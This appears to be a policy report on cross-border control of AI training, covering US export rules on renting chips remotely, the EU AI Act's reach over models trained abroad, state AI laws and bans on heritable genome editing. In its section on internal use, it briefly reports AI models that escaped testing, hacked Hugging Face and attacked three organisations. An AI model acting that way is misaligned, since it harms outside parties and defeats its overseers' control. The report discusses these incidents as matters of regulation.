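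BIS will judge applications case by case. According to a summary in National Law Review (2026), it will consider US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how far the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore and Malaysia have acted mainly against smuggling, but they now have a reason to do more, since their companies' access to chips may depend on it.

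The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore install Nvidia chips in Johor without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. For these exempt transactions, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

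This gives American operators a commercial advantage and puts more of the region's chips under companies that the US government can influence directly, as Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent showed. Section 744.24 still applies to American operators despite the exclusion. If the American company in Johor rents a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence, just as a Malaysian company would.

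### Why no other government has to agree

The United States claims more power over exported chips than the invented state of Arden had. Arden lost its territorial power over Larch's chips once they reached Belmar, and could then act only against Larch itself. Under US export regulations, US jurisdiction follows a listed item abroad and continues through resale, installation and use.

The claim also covers chips that have never been in the United States, including most Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. For these chips, BIS relies on its foreign direct product rules. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rules apply to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant with essential American equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High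 Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction", since using equipment that an American company designed can be enough for the rules to apply.

BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* applied the version for advanced computing chips to items going to "any location worldwide", and BIS kept that scope when it repealed most of the rule in November 2026. A chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia stays under US jurisdiction when a Taiwanese company builds it into a server and a Malaysian company installs the server in Johor. In other cases, a foreign manufacturer can avoid US rules if American content makes up only a small share of its product, but BIS has removed that exemption for anyone who knows that the covered American chips inside are going to a prohibited use.

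The US rule imposes duties on companies, so it did not need Malaysia's consent, whereas a treaty would have. The companies have a reason to comply because they want more American chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it. In December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the list, most of them Chinese but some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean.

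International law supports this claim less strongly than the United States does. A product's origin is not a recognised ground for jurisdiction. The United States can cite Nvidia's nationality, or the protective principle if it argues that Chinese AI threatens its security, but neither ground fits easily when a Malaysian operator rents Taiwanese-made servers to a customer from Beijing. In practice, operators comply more because they need chips than because of the legal theory.

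### The limit read as a limit on training

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS takes the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and doubles it, because each step is a multiplication and an addition. It then multiplies by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 2 × 8, or 15,824.

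Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 H100s. At 8-bit precision, those chips have a combined peak speed of 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. If they sustain half of that, they perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Many developers train at 16-bit precision, which halves the chips' speed, and chips may sustain only a third of their peak. The table gives times for both sets of assumptions.

| Size of training run | 8-bit, half of peak speed | 16-bit, a third of peak speed |
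|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose | 15 days | 46 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US order | 4 years | more than 12 years |

The US limit would therefore be a poor substitute for a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because a developer could stay just under the limit and finish such a run within weeks. It would be better at keeping developers from training the largest models, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 758 chips would take so long that the model would be out of date before it was ready.

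BIS limits how much computing power a company can use at once, while a training threshold limits the total used in training. A developer can therefore stay within the BIS limit and still pass a training threshold by running its chips for longer. At half of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. To enforce a training threshold through chip rentals, a government would also need to know how long each customer had kept its chips and what it had done with them.

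Developers could also rent chips below the limit from several data centers. Ten unconnected data centers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, which could then run ten experiments at once. Pooling the chips for a single run would require a connection that probably makes the data centers "linked". BIS would have to discover that connection from the operators' records, since a cluster of 758 H100s is far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

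### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

China objected immediately. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*) and said that it infringed the rights of Chinese companies. He promised "necessary measures" in response (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). His complaint that Washington is interfering in trade between China and other countries accurately describes how the rule works.

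John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed it to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia the week before. The timing fits his explanation, but officials and members of Congress had been discussing limits on remote access for much longer.

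Lawyers who advise the industry were more worried about the legal basis. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 but which has not become law. Supporters of the bill had told Congress that existing controls did not cover remote access, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had the power.

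BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips, because a seller who ships servers to Malaysia is exporting goods, and Congress has long allowed BIS to set conditions on what happens to goods after export. This argument is persuasive for new shipments but weaker for an operator that already has its chips and continues to rent them out. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

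BIS also maintains that the 2023 licence requirement already covered some rentals. It says a seller needed a licence if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than half of its total computing power, and that companies that broke this requirement should now report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks it as a rule that nobody had noticed. Data centers with one dominant customer, like DayOne's, are the kind at risk, although DayOne's revenue figures do not show who used the computing power at any particular site.

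Customer checks are the first practical difficulty, because Chinese developers had already rented chips through local companies, and an operator that wants the business has little reason to find out who is behind them. The presumption of knowledge puts pressure on sellers to ask, but a seller who receives convincing false papers may see no red flags to resolve. US officials would also need Malaysia's consent to inspect a data center in Johor.

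Divisions within the administration may also weaken enforcement. Global News reports that President Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS is part of Commerce, so the department that reportedly hesitated must now enforce a rule that others wrote. By early December, BIS had published answers to common questions and instructions for companies claiming exclusions. The February deadline will be an early test of enforcement, because BIS will have to decide whether to license Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia, cut off their landlords or let the deadline pass without acting.

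### Chips made without American technology

US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip depends on some American contribution to it. Chips designed without American software and made without American equipment would be outside the foreign direct product rules, and a data center could rent any number of them to Chinese developers. Few advanced chips fit that description today. Many chip factories, including Chinese ones, have bought American machines, so BIS may have jurisdiction over some chips that contain nothing American.

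However, a legal claim is of little use without control over the supply. When a Chinese factory makes a chip for a Chinese data center, no shipment passes through a country where Washington has influence, and threatening to withhold American chips means less to companies that already cannot buy the best ones. By the estimates Feith gave Congress, Huawei's production in 2026 is roughly 280 to 720 times the limit in section 744.24.

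The November rule does make it harder for a Chinese company to use one substitute, which is to design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were data center chips, which need a licence, unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others. It also requires a licence, wherever the chip is going, if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the change will also disrupt Israeli designers, because they cannot qualify as "authorized" and need individual approval.

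Outside China, a data center that bought only Huawei chips would have little to fear from BIS, but it would struggle to get enough of them and to find customers willing to leave Nvidia's software. An operator with both kinds of chip would still be vulnerable, because it could lose future supplies if it rented Nvidia chips to a restricted company. The rule is therefore likely to work best while Nvidia's chips are much better and more plentiful than the alternatives.

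How long that lasts depends partly on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies supply equipment to chip factories. Global News reports that proposals in the Senate would compel both countries to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The United States could write the November rule alone, but it needs their cooperation, whether voluntary or under pressure, to keep Chinese factories from making a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

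## The EU AI Act and models trained outside the EU

The United States tries to control offshore training through chips, while the European Union uses access to its market. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The duties are the same whether the company trained the model in Paris, Johor or Texas.

The EU relies on control of its own market to regulate models trained elsewhere, as the fictional state of Arden does. This works only on developers that want customers in the EU.

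### What a developer outside the EU must do

Article 2, as amended in 2026, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those based outside the EU. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

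Article 51 sets the threshold for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, at 10^25 FLOP. The 30,000 H100s in the Larch example would pass it in about twelve days. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of users and access to tools.

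Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties, which are lighter for some open-source models.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
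| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

Before releasing a model, a provider from outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative within the EU for regulators to deal with. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulators' questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

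The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

None of these duties limits the size of a training run. A developer may train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell it in Europe if it does the paperwork, tests the model and manages the risks. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the Act gives it no power to stop a training run in another country.

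### Recital 106 and copying done abroad

The hardest question about the Act's reach concerns copyright. Developers copy many texts and images to train a model. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, they may copy works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Japan's rules are more permissive, so a developer could copy works there that it could not copy in France.

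Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, extends this duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

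Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, argues that the recital goes too far. The paper is a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. He points out that recitals explain a law but cannot create duties, and that the binding text requires compliance with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan. A developer that followed Japanese law when training there has broken no European copyright rule, and bringing the finished model to Europe involves no further copying of the training data. He finds it unreasonable to fine a company that has obeyed every copyright law that applied to it.

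Other scholars treat the duty as a condition of sale. Quintais cites Giuseppe Abbamonte, who calls the recital a "market entry requirement" that follows from Article 2. On this view, the EU is deciding which products may enter its own market, without declaring that anyone infringed copyright in Japan. A developer that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted similar conditions in other areas. In 2011 it upheld a scheme that charged airlines using European airports for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part outside European airspace. In 2016 it held that the EU's ban on cosmetics tested on animals could cover tests done abroad, if the manufacturer used the results to prove safety for the European market. But those rules were in binding provisions, while the AI Act's condition is in a recital, which isn't binding on its own.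 The airline scheme also met political resistance. China barred its airlines from taking part, the US Congress let its government do the same, and in 2013 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

The condition-of-sale argument is the better one, but it depends on reading the text of Article 53, without the recital, as broad enough to cover copying abroad. That reading is reasonable, because a French newspaper's opt-out is on its website whether the developer's software visits from Paris or Virginia. A duty to "identify and comply with" such notices makes sense even if French copyright law does not apply in Virginia. A court could use the recital to choose this reading over a narrower one.

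The duty to respect opt-outs is called a condition of sale, but in practice it changes how developers collect data in the United States or Japan. An importer can test a toy for lead, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether its developer respected every opt-out. A developer that ignored them may have to train the model again, and few developers will train one model for Europe and another for everyone else.

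Alexander Peukert, a German copyright scholar, has suggested a compromise in which the duty would apply only if the developer copied websites from servers in the EU. Quintais doubts that this would work, because many websites keep copies on servers around the world and a visitor may not know which one sent the page.

No court has settled the point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as an open question. The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, probably won't resolve it. In November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports Szpunar's view that the directive would in principle allow such training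 if the developer had lawful access and the rightholder had not opted out. His opinion does not bind the court, which will rule in the coming months.

The European Parliament has asked for a clearer rule. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a Parliament report proposing that models trained abroad without meeting EU copyright rules be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market". The report has no legal force, and such a ban might conflict with world trade rules, according to the paper. The proposal's supporters apparently do not think recital 106 is enough.

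If the Commission enforces the recital, it will do so under the AI Act, not copyright law. Quintais explains that a breach could lead to a fine but would not by itself let an author sue for infringement. Authors can only complain about a breach to the AI Office. They may be more likely to succeed if they sue over what the model produces. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case against OpenAI, that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. A claim about output in Germany does not depend on where the developer trained the model.

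### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order corrections (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data, because they had published no adequate summary and had not taken part in informal talks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI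 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to already have a representative.

The Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power. This dependence matters most when models are trained abroad. The Office can test a model offered in Europe, but testing will not show how many FLOP its training took, and the Office, like BIS, cannot send inspectors abroad uninvited. Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

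Most of the large American developers have signed the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the list contains no major Chinese developer.

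Refusing to sign the EU code of practice does not exempt a company from the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That is a real incentive for a company with large European sales, but not much of one for a developer with few customers or assets in Europe.

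### Models that stay out of the European market

A developer can avoid the Act by not offering its model in the EU. Meta has come closest to this among the large companies. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denies people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that contain the models. Meta announced a similar restriction in 2024, when its main dispute with European regulators was over data protection, so the licence is better evidence of how companies respond to European regulation in general than of the AI Act's effect.

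A model whose original developer has clearly excluded the EU may still reach Europe through someone else's product. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This closes a gap, though the new provider may have no records of the training and no way to get them.

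Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to control. The Act can cover a developer that publishes a model for download in Europe even if it charges nothing, and the open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. But once people have copied the parameters, the Commission cannot recall them, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

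The Act does not cover models trained and used wholly outside the EU. If Larch trained its model in Belmar and offered it only to customers in Asia, the Act would place no obligations on it, regardless of the size of the training run or how dangerous the model was. The Act therefore protects Europeans from some risks of the products they use, but offers little protection against a model that could cause harm across borders without anyone selling it in Europe.

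### Unreleased models and internal use

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, and some never release them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. Recital 97 also excludes a developer's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use affects people's rights or is essential to providing a product or service to others.

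Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far these exclusions go. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had accessed the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

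In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month but might wait until January. The sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

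The companies have a good argument if the models were not yet on the European market, because the Act's exclusion for testing is broad. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, and a model that escapes from a laboratory fits that definition poorly. The Commission's case would be stronger if the models were already on sale in Europe, or if the incidents exposed weaknesses in how the companies manage the risks of other models on sale there. A decision against the companies would give the EU some influence over what developers that sell in Europe do in their laboratories abroad.

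### California and New York

Two American states impose some duties on large developers that do not depend on a sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

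California's law also covers internal use more directly than the EU's. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These duties apply to a San Francisco company even if it trains its model in Norway or never releases it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets similar thresholds for computing power and revenue, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer based elsewhere can come under the law by offering its model to New Yorkers. The EU Act similarly can cover developers based elsewhere that offer their models in the EU.

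SB 53 has no equivalent clause tying a model to California, so whether it applies to outside companies depends on general limits on state power. US constitutional law leaves states room to set conditions on products sold within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even if the farm is in another state. California needs that argument less than New York or the EU does, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. It would have much more trouble applying SB 53 to a developer in Beijing that did no business in the state.

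## The European ban on heritable genome editing and its spread beyond Europe

The EU AI Act applies to a developer abroad only if the developer wants European customers. In contrast, European states banned heritable genome editing itself, by treaty. This practice involves changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and then using them to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. No state outside the Council of Europe has joined the treaty, but dozens of non-member states have rules against the practice, and China and Japan have made it a crime. Some supporters of a halt to AI training cite this as a case where states gave up a powerful technology. How good a precedent it is depends on why the bans spread.

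### What Article 13 forbids

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) is usually called the Oviedo Convention, after the Spanish city where states first signed it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Convention came into force in December 1999 and covers consent to treatment, medical research, organ donation and genetics.

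Article 13 sets two conditions for any attempt to modify the human genome. The purpose must be preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic, which rules out enhancement, and the aim must not be to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". A doctor may edit the blood cells of a patient with sickle cell disease because the patient's children will not inherit the change, but may not edit an embryo and implant it, even to prevent the same disease.

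Because the second condition depends on the aim, it does not stop cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm. A doctor who edits an embryo to cure it could also argue that the aim was to treat that embryo and that the effect on later generations was incidental. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019), in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, argue that people often misread the text.

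The Council's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 after CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made editing embryos practical. It decided in 2021 to keep the wording and published clarifications the next year (Council of Europe, *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, 2022). According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022), the article applies to research as well as treatment. Scientists may modify embryos, eggs or sperm to gain knowledge that serves a permitted purpose, but nobody may use them for procreation. This largely answers the argument about aims, although a committee's reading of a treaty carries less weight than an amendment would.

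According to *Heritable human genome editing*, an article on human rights law, the ban is absolute because Article 26 of the Convention does not let parties make exceptions to it. But a state can enter a reservation when it joins if its existing law conflicts with a provision. Armenia did this with the ban on choosing a child's sex, because its law allows that choice for families with three children of the same sex. A state that already permitted heritable editing could try the same with Article 13, though no party has done so.

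The Convention leaves enforcement to its parties, which must provide sanctions in their own law. It does not require them to punish citizens who break the rule abroad, and it contains no trade measures against non-parties. It also does not cover all the territory of its parties, because Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and Moldova applies the Convention only where its government is in control.

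### Which states have joined

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 parties to the convention, as did the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* page in July 2026. Writers still often give the number as 29, which was correct until 2023, but Andorra and Armenia have since ratified.

| Position | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
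| Ratified | 31 | Includes France, Spain, Switzerland and Türkiye |
| Signed but not ratified | 6 | Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Council members that never signed | 9 | Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco, the United Kingdom |
| Non-members on the chart, none of which has signed | 6 | Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico, the United States |

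Britain and Germany stayed out of the Convention for nearly opposite reasons. British law lets scientists create embryos for research, which Article 18 forbids. German critics thought the Convention allowed too much, mainly in research on people who cannot consent, such as patients with advanced dementia. Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Council of Europe's ministers voted to adopt it.

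Much of Western Europe already agreed on restricting heritable genome editing when the Oviedo Convention opened for signature in 1997. Britain and Germany had both restricted genetic changes to embryos in laws passed in 1990, and neither stayed out of the Convention because it wanted to allow edited babies. France put a ban in its civil code in 1994 but did not ratify the Convention until 2011. The EU also forbids clinical trials that alter participants' heritable DNA, a rule that binds Germany, Ireland and other EU members outside the Convention.

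*Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called on all members to ratify the convention and pass national bans, and said that the ban should stay even if the technique became safe. The Committee of Ministers (2024), which represents the governments, also urged ratification, but only encouraged members to "take due account" of the call for national bans. Armenia is the only state to have ratified since.

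The Convention is open to states outside the Council, including those that helped to draft it, but none has joined in more than 25 years. The treaty's breadth is probably part of the reason. To join, a government that agrees with Article 13 must also accept, or formally reserve against, rules on embryo research and organ removal, but it can ban heritable editing at home without doing either.

### Counting national bans

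Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, made the broadest count of such bans. They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries, read the relevant passages and classified each country by what its documents allowed. They published the documents and excerpts alongside the results so that others could check them. In *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, the Center for Genetics and Society, where two of the researchers worked, breaks down the numbers:

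| Result for heritable editing | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Policy too unclear to classify | 3 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |
| Policies on embryo or germ-cell editing, but none on heritable use | 18 |
| No relevant policy found | 10 |

Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibit heritable editing, which is 96% of the 78 that address it directly. If those 75 include all 29 countries that were then parties to the Convention, the other 46 had prohibited it without being bound by the treaty. National rules therefore account for more of the spread than ratification does, and for all of it outside the Council of Europe.

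The survey does not show that a determined clinic would have nowhere to go. The 78 countries are about 40% of the world's total, and more than 110 others either had no rule on heritable editing or were not in the survey. A country that has never considered the question may suit a clinic as well as one that permits the practice.

The survey also counts a rule without a penalty as a prohibition. Hunt's July 2026 CNN article, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, refers to "the law in 70 countries", and the Center for Genetics and Society wrote in 2022 of policies with the force of law in 70 countries. Both figures appear to be the survey's 70 outright prohibitions. Since the researchers included guidelines and codes, the number of countries where someone could go to prison for heritable genome editing was probably below 70. Laws passed since 2020 will have raised that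 number.

Levrier challenged the survey's classification of France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier*, the researchers replied that he had cited a report, unspecified debates in the French parliament and comments on social media, while they had used official texts. They had classified countries by their current rules and did not count proposals for change. That is a sensible way to run a survey, but the results can age quickly.

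South Africa is now the hardest country to classify. Its 2024 guidelines on health research ethics included a section setting conditions for research on heritable editing. Baylis and Katie Hasson, another of the survey's researchers, read this as making South Africa the first country to explicitly permit the practice. Others pointed out that guidelines cannot override the country's National Health Act, which restricts the manipulation of embryos, though how far that restriction extends beyond cloning is disputed. At the least, the claim that no country permits heritable editing is less secure than it was in 2020.

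### China after He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. According to *Regulating Genome Editing Under International Human Rights Law* (Yotova 2020), he had worked with seven couples in which the father had HIV, and had used CRISPR to try to make their children resistant to the virus. The embryos were not at real risk of catching HIV from their parents, so scientific associations saw the work as enhancement. His team also failed to reproduce the known protective mutation, created a new one with unknown effects and caused unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

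China was not a party to the Convention, but it already had ethical guidelines that prohibited what He Jiankui did. The guidelines were not binding and did not stop him. Scientists in many countries condemned his work, as did the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Chinese law had no offence of implanting an edited embryo, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. A year later the legislature added one to Article 336 of the criminal code. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* quotes the addition, which covers "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies". The most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison. BioEdge calls the change retrospective, but He was already in prison under the existing law.

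The scandal is the best explanation for the Chinese law. The guidelines had existed for some 15 years without becoming a criminal prohibition, the legislature acted about two years after the announcement, and the new offence describes almost exactly what He Jiankui had done. The Convention did not bind China. International opinion may have helped indirectly, because the reaction abroad embarrassed a government that wanted its scientists to be respected. The guidelines mattered too, because with them in place officials did not need to debate whether the practice was wrong before punishing it.

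China could punish He Jiankui because he had worked on its territory and stayed there. It also knew what he had done because he publicised it, and a scientist who kept quiet would have been much harder to catch.

Russia, which has never signed the Convention, had a similar opportunity to become a haven. In October 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov reported editing human eggs to prevent deafness and said he intended to use such eggs to start a pregnancy. The health ministry said clinical use would be premature, and nobody has reported a birth from his work. This is only one case, but it suggests that a state can discourage the practice without a treaty when its officials see little to gain from it.

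### Japan's law of July 2026

Japan could have signed the Convention in 1997 but relied on guidelines instead. The Science Council of Japan later warned that the editing that led to the 2018 births would not have been a crime in Japan. Officials could have withdrawn a researcher's public funding, but that is a weak threat to a private clinic. The Council also thought that one country's rules were not enough when people could move so easily between countries.

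In December 2025 a Japanese government expert panel concluded that "legal regulation is necessary", according to Science Japan. The cabinet approved a bill in April 2026, the lower house passed it in June, and the upper house passed it on 17 July. Violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen (about $63,000), or both, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The ban takes effect on 24 July 2027.

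The law forbids anyone to place an edited embryo, or an embryo made from edited eggs or sperm, in the womb of a woman or an animal. It exempts animal experiments in which a placenta cannot form. The government can extend the law to techniques that change how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send the government a plan at least 60 days before they create, acquire, import or use edited embryos. During that time, ministers can order changes or stop the work.

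This gives Japan two points of control, the laboratory and the clinic. Control at the clinic is stronger because it applies wherever the editing took place. A Japanese doctor who implants an embryo edited by a foreign laboratory commits the same crime as if it had been edited in Japan.

Japan's law is much weaker when the implantation happens abroad. It contains no clause on acts outside Japan, so a Japanese couple could travel to a clinic in a country without a ban and come home pregnant. Laboratories also do not have to notify the government before they export an edited embryo, only promptly afterwards, although the guidelines ministers are now writing could add conditions. Tsutomu Sawai, a bioethicist at Hiroshima University, made a similar point in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (UA.News, 2026) reports his warning that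 people may seek the procedure in countries with weaker rules, and his call for international coordination.

Enforcement inside Japan also has a gap. Ministers can inspect and demand reports from people who have notified them of their work, but someone planning a secret pregnancy would not notify anyone. To address this, the Diet, Japan's parliament, attached a resolution to the law asking the government to set up a channel for tips and to work with the police where necessary, according to the summary by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律（令和８年７月17日成立）の概要* (2026).

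Nation Thailand's *Japan takes action as human genome-editing runs out of control* attributes Japan's move from guidelines to legislation to the births in China, where guidelines had failed. Japanese scientists then told the government that its own guidelines had the same weakness. Parliament still took nearly eight years to act, which is consistent with the government's earlier preference for guidelines because legislation is hard to change as technology advances. European laws gave Japanese officials an example to follow, but the Convention seems to have played little part.

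### The call for a moratorium and the case for lifting bans

In 2025 three bodies that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable editing: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* in Managed Healthcare Executive reports their reasons. Bruce Levine, a former president of the International Society, said scientists lacked the tools to make the technique safe and would continue to lack them for at least ten years. David Barrett, who leads the American Society, saw no compelling medical need for it.

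The three bodies wanted governments to strengthen legal bans, institutions to deny funding and academic rewards to anyone doing unsanctioned work, and suppliers to restrict access to equipment and materials. The measures by institutions and suppliers do not depend on the law of the country where a scientist works, so they could help against havens. Suppliers would find it difficult to restrict editing tools, however, because thousands of laboratories use the same ones for ordinary research.

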